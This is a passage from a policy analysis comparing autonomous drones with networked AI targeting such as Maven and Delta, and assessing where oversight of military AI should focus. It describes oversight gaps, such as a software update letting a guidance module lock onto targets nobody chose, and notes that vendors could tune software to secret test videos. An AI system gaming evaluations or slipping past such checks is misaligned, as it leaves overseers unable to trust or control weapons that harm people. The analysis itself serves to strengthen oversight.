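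Both sides have also found ways to keep the link to their drones despite jamming. Russia has turned to mesh networks between its drones, The Strategist reports, and Azov puts Starlink on the same drones that carry AI guidance. In the Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*, James Andreasen, an American Apache instructor who spent six months with the mission supporting Ukraine, says that experienced Ukrainian pilots often fly the final attack by hand because they get more kills that way, and that they find the software most useful when the link starts to fail. Jamming therefore makes autonomy a valuable backup but hasn't made the link unnecessary.

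#### Fast improvement

Cheap drones change very quickly. The Azov officer said that everything from navigation to control systems can be obsolete within three months, and that the Russians may jam a whole set of frequencies within a month. He advised the United States to give every unit its own drone laboratory. According to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, mid-range attack drones cost thousands of dollars each, so nobody loses much by abandoning a design.

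However, much of this change only cancels out what the enemy has done. Changing a drone's frequencies every month does not make it more autonomous. The cheapest drones also have the least capacity for autonomy because their processors are weak. Steckler found that models able to reason about a scene run far too slowly on a drone for use in battle. Large aircraft such as Anduril's YFQ-44A, an uncrewed wingman for fighter jets, will probably soon be able to carry enough computers and sensors for autonomy, but they are neither cheap nor quick to replace.

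Networks can improve quickly as well. The XVIII Airborne Corps and Delta's programmers have both produced software updates more than twice a month. In both cases, as with the drones, developers work closely with users. Speed of improvement therefore gives autonomy an advantage over JADC2, but a much smaller one over Maven or Delta.

#### Permission

The conclusion also depends on commanders letting the weapons act alone, which supporters of the argument rarely mention. Azov's software can already find, identify and attack a target without an operator. The officer said the corps leaves the decision to a person by policy, because it does not want to rely too much on AI. BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* found similar caution among Ukrainian developers.

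Russia has not made this choice. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian forces intercepted a Russian V2U drone, which picks its own targets, near Pokrovsk in October 2025. It adds that Russia has since unveiled the Geran-4, which also strikes on its own. If such drones work well, Ukraine's policy may not last. According to NPR, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy thinks AI may take the lead in combat decisions by 2027.

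American commanders have their own reasons for delay. Pilots told Steckler that they waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Better weapon guidance would not have shortened either wait. But requiring permission limits only what the weapons do alone. An army can still buy thousands of self-guiding drones and forbid its troops to use the automatic mode.

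### Eight barriers

Steckler's August 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight kinds, using drones as the main case. The second and third columns below apply his list to networks as well, based on the record of past programs. The last column is based on his view of what a total war with a country like China would change.

| Barrier | Harder for | Why | In a total war |
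|---|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Autonomy | Small drones have weak processors and little training data | Eases, but slowly |
| Cultural inertia | Both | Pilots resist drones; services resist sharing | Eases after early losses |
| Bureaucratic processes | Integration | More offices have to agree | Eases quickly |
| Political obstacles | Autonomy | The public worries about "killer robots" | Eases first |
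| Industrial capacity | Autonomy | Drones need motors, batteries and cheap labor | Largely remains |
| Testing | Depends on price | Troops can test a cheap drone themselves, but not a whole network | Speeds up |
| Integration into units | Integration, at least at first | Many units have to change their habits together | Largely remains |
| Oversight | Autonomy | People must approve the use of force | Eases somewhat |

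Expensive weapons take longer to test and approve because mistakes with them cost more. The Navy's Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, first flew about a year after its 2012 contract, but the Pentagon did not clear it for operations until 2019. Ukraine can approve a cheap drone in two weeks.

More of the barriers constrain autonomy than integration, which is surprising given how much faster drones have spread in Ukraine. The likely explanation is that Ukraine has overcome the industrial barrier and the United States has not. After the second round of its Drone Dominance competition, the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*). Ukraine uses about 9,000 a day, so that order would last it less than a week.

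America's strengths, money and software companies, help more with networks than with drones. Ukraine's record is therefore a better guide to what drones can do than to how fast the Pentagon will field them.

### Two forces and a jammer

Imagine two equal forces that each send out 100 drones a day. In one force, the drones guide themselves through the final approach, but the crews have no network and must find their own targets. In the other, crews pilot their drones all the way to the target, but a network shows every crew what the others have seen.

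The hit rates are Kirichenko's figures for light jamming (50 percent for good pilots, 80 percent with guidance) and the midpoints of CSIS's ranges for heavy jamming (15 and 75 percent). The chances of finding a target are invented. Crews find one 40 percent of the time without a network and 80 percent of the time with one, falling to 60 percent when jamming delays their reports.

| Force | Hits under light jamming | Hits under heavy jamming |
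|---|---|---|
| Self-guiding drones, no network | 0.4 × 0.8 = 32 per 100 | 0.4 × 0.75 = 30 per 100 |
| Network, piloted drones | 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per 100 | 0.6 × 0.15 = 9 per 100 |
| Both | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per 100 | 0.6 × 0.75 = 45 per 100 |

The network is worth more than guidance under light jamming and much less under heavy jamming. The invented numbers matter less than the ratios. Guidance makes a drone 1.6 times as likely to hit under light jamming, so the network is worth more only if it makes crews more than 1.6 times as likely to find a target. Under heavy jamming it would have to make them more than five times as likely, which seems implausible unless crews without a network can barely find targets.

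The result would change if the network's pilots flew drones on fiber-optic cables. They could then keep their 50 percent hit rate under heavy jamming and tie the self-guiding force at 30 hits, as long as the targets were within reach of the cable. The result would also change if the jammers covered the whole route, instead of sitting close to the targets as the example assumes. Pilots in both forces would lose the video they search with, and only drones that can find targets by themselves would be of much use.

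The example also leaves out waste. Without a network, two crews may attack the same truck, or one may attack a truck that another has already destroyed.

An exercise in Germany was a rough test of the value of shared information. Andreasen reports that a Ukrainian element about the size of a platoon stopped an American armored brigade. The Ukrainians had Delta, specialized crews and authority to act on what they saw, while the Americans often saw parts of the battle but could not pass the information on fast enough. This is one observer's account of one exercise, and Andreasen wants the Army to license Delta. He also attributes the result as much to organization as to software, so the exercise doesn't show what the software would have achieved alone.

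### Integration by accretion

Maven and Delta grew through neither bottom-up autonomy nor top-down integration. Each began with a product that did one job for people who wanted it, then added other functions and users. We can call this integration by accretion.

Connecting 100 systems to one hub takes about 100 adapters, the same number as with a common standard. But nobody has to negotiate a format first, because the hub already has one. The owners of each new system also have a reason to write their own adapter, since the users they want are already on the hub.

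Ukraine's defense minister ordered the launch of Mission Control, Delta's tool for planning and recording drone flights, at the end of January 2026. Two months later every Ukrainian corps was using it, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Two months since the launch of Mission Control within the DELTA ecosystem*. The ministry also abolished two reports that could take busy units several hours to fill in, so crews had a reason to switch.

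The ministry says this usually takes years, but Mission Control wasn't new. According to an earlier ministry announcement, *The Mission Control module is now accessible to all DELTA users*, over 300 units had already used it to complete more than 200,000 missions. At the reported rate of 900 a day, that would have taken more than seven months. So the two months measure how fast an order can spread software that many soldiers already use.

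Accretion has weaknesses. A hub's first job shapes how it grows, and Andreasen finds that Maven, which developed in headquarters, hasn't given small units anything as easy to use as Delta. The United States may also end up with several hubs, since the Army is building its own data layer for NGC2 while the joint commands use Maven. Connecting two hubs is much easier than connecting hundreds of systems, but someone still has to be responsible for the link.

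Andreasen would also require drones in the Army's competitions to send their video and detections to a shared picture, so that every new drone would help build the network. This requirement would slow small firms down by bringing back some of the agreements they have been able to skip. The Army should therefore probably wait until it has a hub that troops like, as Ukraine did.

### Three answers

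Autonomy will probably outpace integration planned from above in units fielded, but it is behind integration built up piece by piece. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). That is about 110 a day, or a little over 1 percent of the drones it uses. Many smaller drones also have guidance, but nobody has published how many. Delta, meanwhile, serves the whole force. In the United States, Maven has more than 100,000 users, while only one division was due to have all of NGC2 by this summer. There is about a 50 percent chance that American forces will have received 50,000 drones with terminal guidance by the end of 2028. The planned purchases are large enough and the guidance modules are cheap, but Replicator also had large plans and fell short of them.

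Neither networks nor guidance software is clearly ahead on tasks done without a person, because they automate different parts of the kill chain. Networks do more of the searching, and guidance software does more of the final attack. Ukraine's defense ministry says that Delta's video software spots 70 percent of the enemy vehicles visible in the footage it processes, in about 2.2 seconds each, but its account in Andreasen doesn't mention false alarms. A person usually still decides whether to strike, though Ukraine could change that without new technology. There is perhaps a 35 percent chance that by the end of 2027 a Ukrainian official will publicly confirm routine attacks on ground targets without operator approval. Pressure from Russia's drones makes this more likely, while the concerns of Ukraine's allies make it less so.

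Autonomy still lags in its share of military effect. Drones destroyed 80 percent of the targets Ukraine hit in 2025, according to defense officials cited in Osborne's *Ukraine Uses 80% Drones For Russian Target Strikes*. By September 2026 they accounted for 95 percent of strikes, according to former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026). But people flew most of those drones, so the figures show the success of cheap drones, not of autonomy.

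An analyst quoted in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* attributes Russia's weaker attacks partly to improved drones, but much more to better coordination of drones, infantry and artillery. That coordination depends on training and command as well as networks, so it only partly supports the case for integration. The best evidence for autonomy is the campaign against Russian supply trucks. RSIS reports 130 strikes on logistics vehicles in May 2026 that analysts could assess, and the Azov officer says the campaign has caused fuel shortages. If the campaign keeps working after the Russians adapt, autonomy's share of the effect could grow much faster than the share of drones that use it.

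The gap is wider for the United States. Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran, while the Pentagon has published no hit rate for LUCAS, its cheap attack drone. Integrated targeting software will probably account for more American hits than cheap drones through at least 2028, unless a capable enemy cuts the software's links during a war.

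## Where oversight of military AI should focus

Targeting software and cheap drones both need oversight, and nobody has enough inspectors to watch both closely. Good oversight needs someone outside the team that builds or uses a system who can see what it does and can delay, change or stop it. Several offices now do part of this job, mostly with procedures they wrote for equipment that stayed the same for years.

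### The existing checks

Congress and GAO track spending on military AI. They can see how much the Pentagon wants to spend on Maven, and GAO can ask whether a program has a schedule and a cost estimate, but neither body routinely measures how often a program's software is wrong.

The Pentagon's test office looks at performance. It approves the operational test plans of the largest programs and any others it chooses to oversee. Smaller programs mostly do their own testing.

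Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), adds a review for autonomous weapon systems. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before troops get it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part both times. The officials check that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or request instructions, and that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

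The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. A Pentagon official suggested otherwise in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop." That may describe current practice, but the directive includes a procedure for approving weapons that work without a human operator in the loop.

Its exemptions are broad. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has chosen don't need the senior review, even if software steers them in the final approach. Human-supervised defenses against incoming drones or missiles are also exempt. This second exemption probably covers many of the counter-drone weapons that the Pentagon is trying to approve faster, described in Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The deputy secretary can also waive the review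 in urgent cases.

Outsiders can't tell how strict the review is. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that a department spokesperson would not discuss it for any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the department was still "largely unforthcoming."

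Military lawyers separately review each weapon that the Pentagon plans to buy or modify. They ask, for instance, whether troops can aim it at a particular military target. They judge the type of weapon and its intended use, not each shot.

The targeting procedure includes a check of each target before anyone approves a strike. In December 2023 the Pentagon issued department-wide orders on reducing harm to civilians (Myers 2023, *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes*).

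AI developers can also set conditions, such as forbidding certain uses of their models. They usually know a model's weaknesses better than the customer does, but they may not be able to see what the military does with it on a classified network.

### A $300 module gets an update

Suppose an Army brigade buys 5,000 terminal guidance modules at $300 each. After a pilot locks onto a truck, the software steers the drone for the last 500 meters. The purchase costs $1.5 million, so Congress and GAO will probably never notice it.

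The senior review doesn't apply, because the pilot chooses the target. The directive still requires realistic tests, no matter how the Pentagon buys the weapon. But the test office is unlikely to oversee such a small purchase, so the Army would have to test it. Army lawyers would review the module, or treat it as part of a drone they had already cleared.

A few months later the manufacturer sends out new software. The old version stopped tracking the truck if it drove behind a barn. The new one searches for the truck and locks on again, which pilots like because it saves drones. But if a different truck comes out and the software locks on to that one, it has picked a target that no person chose.

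The directive allows an operator to select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and let the weapon attack it. A general type, such as one model of tank, doesn't count as a specific group. A drone that locks onto any similar truck has therefore arguably become an autonomous weapon, and the Army needs senior approval to use it.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a harder case, in which a brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the directive leaves it unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. The article also describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can find and track targets themselves, though Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes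 the final decision to attack. The same drone could be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on how the military sets it up, and an update can change the setup overnight.

The directive requires the senior review for any modification that makes a weapon autonomous, and it bars commanders from modifying a weapon beyond its approval. These rules cover the barn problem, but they work only if somebody in the brigade reads the notes that came with the update and recognizes a legal problem in something the manufacturer advertises as a convenience. The targeting procedure wouldn't help, because the staff would have checked the truck the pilot selected.

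### Maven gets a new model

Suppose the Pentagon replaces the language model that helps Maven's users search detections and rank targets. This is realistic, since the department planned this year to move its classified AI work off Anthropic's models.

Congress and GAO can easily find Maven in the budget, but a change of model is a detail within a software license. Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapons, so no senior official has to approve the change. The lawyers' weapons review probably doesn't apply either, for the same reason. The test office could choose to oversee Maven, and doing so should be easier now that the software is becoming a program of record.

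The September software rules that Harper described should help more, because they apply before and after deployment. Their weakness is that the organization checking the new model may be eager to use it.

The other safeguard is the staff who review each recommendation. Suppose they review 1,000 a day, the old model gets 100 wrong, and the reviewers catch 95 percent of the errors, so five bad targets get through. If the new model gets 200 wrong, ten get through, even though the reviewers are just as careful. In a cell of 20 people, each would see about ten bad recommendations a day instead of five and might not think much of it, but the change would be obvious to someone who could add up everyone's decisions.

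| Check | Module and its update | New model inside Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Budget and GAO | Too small to notice | Covers the program, not the model |
| Operational test | Left to the Army | Only if the test office chooses to oversee Maven |
| Senior review | Exempt, unless someone notices that the software now picks targets | Outside the directive |
| Legal review of weapons | At purchase, and again if the Army treats the update as a modification | Probably none |
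| Targeting procedure | Covers the target the pilot chose | Covers each recommendation before a strike |
| Vendor's terms | Probably few | Covers only uses that the vendor forbids and can detect |

CSIS proposes closing part of this gap by changing a definition. In its paper on defining autonomy, CSIS notes that the directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it does, not by its hardware. Software that assigns targets to drones could soon fit that description, so CSIS would apply the directive to any agent that fits it, whether the agent runs in a missile or on a server.

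The reasoning is sound, but the change would do little for now. The new definition would not cover Maven as long as a person approves each target. CSIS describes the scope as any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which could include software that schedules fuel for bombers. The senior review is also too slow for software that teams like the XVIII Airborne Corps' update more than twice a month.

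### Changes to the rules

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. No revision appears to have been published as of early December, so the 2023 version is the latest available to the public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or kept the revision internal. There is about a 65 percent chance that it will publish a revised directive by the end of June 2027.

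Yearly reviews make sense for a technology that changes this quickly. The rest of the memorandum is mostly about speed. It orders agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to get the most advanced models from several suppliers. But it also calls for standard ways of testing military AI within 120 days and for an AI test range, if Congress pays for one. It makes commanders accountable for protecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties, but doesn't define how much human judgment a strike requires.

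Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, worried that a rushed revision would weaken the safeguards. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by recommendations from AI software, and whether the Pentagon's drone-buying group had any staff assigned to preventing civilian harm. He asked for a reply by June 26 but had not received one when NOTUS published its report. Michael Horowitz, who was in charge of updating the directive in 2022, was less worried, because the military wants reliable weapons. He thought Congress should write the human role into law.

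The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense policy bill, finished on June 10, would turn the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it. The military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central repository would collect failures and near misses. The bill would also forbid letting AI decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. These provisions mostly follow a Democratic bill, but the committee's Republican majority accepted them, which improves their chances of becoming law. In the same draft, the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI.

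The bill relies heavily on the test office to decide whether these systems work against an enemy who adapts. In May 2025 Hegseth cut about 74 percent of that office's staff, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. The services have a stake in the results of their own tests, though supporters of the cuts can argue that the office duplicated that work. The office was also the part of the Pentagon that publicly reported how badly the Army's vehicle radio was doing. If Congress gives the office new duties without restoring its staff, the new law could do very little.

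Targeting doctrine may be changing too, though the evidence is poor. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Chinese-language story from a Russian state news agency, relays Western press reports about an internal Pentagon document. By this account, the revised doctrine still has people initiate every attack but allows for a later move to systems in which AI would do so under human control. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs described the revision as the result of several years of study. Russia has an interest in making American forces look reckless, so the details need a better source.

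#### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon wanted AI contracts that allowed any lawful use, but Anthropic wanted to keep its model Claude out of fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth then moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

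Both sides had reasonable arguments. A government that answers to voters should set the rules for its own army, and commanders can't depend on software that a company might withdraw during a war. But Anthropic knew its model's limits, and there is little law on autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" permits a lot. Neither of Anthropic's restrictions would have stopped Claude from ranking targets for a person to approve, so the dispute had little to do with how Maven mostly uses such models.

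NSPM-11 favors the government. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system that troops rely on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, with waivers of up to a year allowed. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring tells clients to expect the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements. Companies will therefore have less power to check how the military uses their models. But the rule about approving changes could be useful, because the government could test each new version before approving it.

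#### The talks in Geneva

International rules are further off. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade, and Just Security notes that the UN wanted a binding treaty against fully autonomous ones by 2026. Governments met in Geneva from November 16 to 20 to discuss what *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) described as the possible basis of a future agreement. Russia blocked formal negotiations, and the 128 countries agreed only to keep talking until 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*).

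A treaty might not have covered the module or Maven. Countries haven't agreed on what an autonomous weapon is or on what people must do. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the United States requires appropriate human judgment, Britain appropriate human oversight, and NATO appropriate judgment and care. American diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016 by arguing, correctly, that the right amount of judgment depends on the situation. A crew defending a ship from missiles has seconds, while planners choosing a building to bomb may have days. But an inspector can't use any of these phrases to decide whether 72 seconds per target is enough.

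### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, American forces struck a girls' school in Minab. NOTUS describes the strike as a mistake and says the school was labeled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. It also cites reports that Claude helped with the first day's roughly 1,000 strikes.

Those reports don't show that AI chose the school. The Pentagon does not appear to have published full findings from an investigation, and the public evidence fits at least two accounts. A planner may have taken the building from an old target list without AI. Or software may have pulled the same outdated entry from a database and moved it up the list, giving staff less time or less reason to question it. A third possibility, that image recognition mistook a school for a base, fits the reports less well, because they attribute the error to old data.

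Critics go beyond the evidence when they treat Minab as proof of what AI does in war. Officials do too when they treat outdated data as proof that AI played no role, because Maven is designed to combine old and new data quickly. A record of what the software recommended, when, and from which database entry would probably show whether AI played a role.

The most useful check in either case would have been a routine one. The Pentagon could flag any building that nobody has looked at recently and have an analyst recheck it before a strike. If each recheck took 30 minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 people. That is feasible when planners have weeks to prepare, as they often do for the first day of an air campaign. It would be much harder for targets that appear during the fighting.

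Neither Directive 3000.09 nor a treaty on autonomous weapons would have made a difference in Minab unless the weapon chose its own target, and nobody has reported that it did. The mistake seems to have happened in the targeting process, where fewer of the new rules apply.

### Small weapons or targeting software?

Some people would move oversight toward small, fast-changing weapons because they expect these to spread first. That is plausible, given how quickly guidance modules have improved in Ukraine. The Pentagon is also moving money toward such weapons. According to CSIS, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which replaced Replicator, had a budget of $225 million, and the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for it in fiscal 2027. That is 36 times what the department wants for expanding access to Maven.

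Another premise is that current checks miss small weapons, as the barn example suggests. The last is that these weapons' mistakes are hard to contain, because a flawed update could reach thousands of drones in many units before anybody noticed the pattern. Gallego adds that an enemy might cause such mistakes on purpose. If Russia or China could trick an American drone into hitting a village in an allied country, that country might close its bases to American forces.

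This argument is weakest on the amount of harm. A pilot still chooses most targets, a small drone carries a small warhead, and a crew can often see on video that something has gone wrong. But the crew loses that video when the link fails, which is when guidance software matters most.

One argument for focusing oversight on integrated targeting is the number of strikes it supports. Maven helped the United States hit 13,000 targets in 38 days. Another is that one model can serve many headquarters and repeat the same mistake in all of them at once. Because a handful of offices and one main vendor control Maven, a small team of inspectors could also cover many strikes, while checking every brigade's drones would take a much larger team.

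Maven is easier to inspect than 5,000 modules, but that doesn't make it more likely to kill the wrong people, though those who want oversight to focus on it sometimes argue as if it did. Staff also check each of Maven's recommendations, although, judging by Minab, these checks don't always work.

The disagreement depends mainly on the number of strikes, the share that are mistakes, and how many people each mistake harms. Nobody has published real error rates, so the ones here are invented. If 1 percent of 13,000 airstrikes were mistakes, there would be 130 mistakes. If a tenth of the 60,000 drones the Pentagon plans to buy had guidance software, and 1 percent of their attacks were mistakes, there would be 60. The drones' error rate would have to be a little more than twice that of the airstrikes to cause as many mistakes. If a bomb dropped on the wrong building harms five times as many people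 as a mistaken attack by a small drone, the drones' error rate would have to be almost 11 times as high to do as much harm.

For now, oversight should probably stay mostly on targeting software, because it produces more strikes and a few people could inspect it. Small weapons need a simpler rule that applies when an update lets the software pick a target. Oversight should shift toward small weapons if American forces start routinely letting drones attack without an operator's approval, or if published error rates show that guidance software is much worse than targeting software.

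### Four proposals

| Proposal | Cost | Guidance module | Maven | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review after each software update | Low if tests are automatic | Yes, if units report updates | Yes | Contract officers, who can refuse the new version |
| Test ranges for cheap systems | Moderate | Yes | Little | The services and the new drone command, before they buy |
| Incident reporting | Low | Yes, if crews notice and report | Yes | Congress, through the defense bill |
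| Logs of machine recommendations | Very low for storage | Partly | Yes | Maven's program office and the inspector general |

A review after each update would have to be mostly automatic. If American units used 140 kinds of drone, as many as Ukraine approved in nine months of 2024, and each got new software once a month, there would be 1,680 updates a year, or about seven every working day. Senior officials can't review that many. A computer could run each new version on a fixed set of videos that the company has never seen and compare its score with the previous version's. People would review an update if its score fell, or if the software could now attack something that the operator had not chosen. This would catch the barn problem if some of the videos showed one truck going into a barn and a different one coming out.

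The same method would work for a new model in Maven, and the Pentagon already pays companies to label images. The difficulty is keeping the test videos secret. Once a company learns what is in them, it can tune its software to them, so the Pentagon would have to keep replacing some of the videos.

Test ranges would show whether a weapon works outside the computer, but only with enough trials. If a module attacks the wrong target 1 percent of the time, the chance that it gets through n trials without a mistake is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent at 299 trials. Testers would therefore need about 300 trials without a mistake to be reasonably confident that the true error rate is under 1 percent.

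Cheap weapons are much easier to test properly than expensive ones. With $500 drones and $300 modules, 300 trials would cost $240,000 even if every drone were destroyed, compared with $30 million for 300 trials of $100,000 Switchblades. A drone without a warhead can also fly again after breaking off its attack. The bigger costs would be land, staff and realistic jamming. A range also can't represent every place where troops might fight, which matters because Maven's models did badly in new terrain. NSPM-11's proposed AI test range could meet part of the need for test facilities, but the memorandum doesn't say whether small units and firms could use it.

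Incident reporting would be cheap and would provide the missing error rates. The Senate committee's repository would include near misses, which are more common than disasters and which people are more willing to discuss. Civil aviation has had a similar system since the 1970s. NASA runs it instead of the agency that punishes pilots, and pilots who promptly report their own mistakes get some protection from penalties. The military would need similar safeguards, because Steckler's account of the Apache and Shadow drone pairing suggests that officers who report failures expect it to hurt their careers.

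Reporting misses mistakes that nobody notices. For example, a crew that loses its video in the last 300 meters may never learn what its drone hit. There is about a 55 percent chance that the final fiscal 2027 defense policy bill will require a repository of some kind.

For integrated targeting, logging the software's recommendations gives the most oversight for the money. Each entry would include the image or database record the software used and its date, the model version, the target's ranking, and who accepted or rejected the recommendation. If each entry took a megabyte, 5,000 recommendations a day would take up less than two terabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. An inspector could use the logs to see that a new model's recommendations were rejected twice as often as the old one's, or that one cell accepted every recommendation within seconds. After a strike like the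 one at Minab, investigators could find out within hours whether the software had proposed the target.

The military can fairly object that the logs would be among its most sensitive secrets, and that an enemy who stole them would learn how Americans choose targets. This is a reason to keep them on classified networks and let only cleared inspectors and congressional staff read them. The logs wouldn't show why a person clicked "accept." They would be less useful for small drones, which usually destroy themselves, though the pilot's control station could keep the video up to the moment the link failed.

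Congress has more power than usual to enforce these proposals, because the Pentagon wants it to give Autonomous Warfare Command buying powers. The command's mission statement that Vincent quotes is about building cheap unmanned weapons quickly and "winning the cost exchange," and doesn't mention testing. Congress could grant the powers on the condition that the command tests each software version and reports incidents. The condition would matter less if Hegseth relied on existing powers instead, but the command would still need Congress for money.

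Oversight should also cover waivers, because an urgent need can remove the senior review entirely. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, congressional drafters have written a rule that would give the secretary 30 days to tell the defense committees about any waiver, including its reason and duration. A secret annex could hold the details. The reports would cost almost nothing, and Congress would at least learn how often the Pentagon skips its own review.
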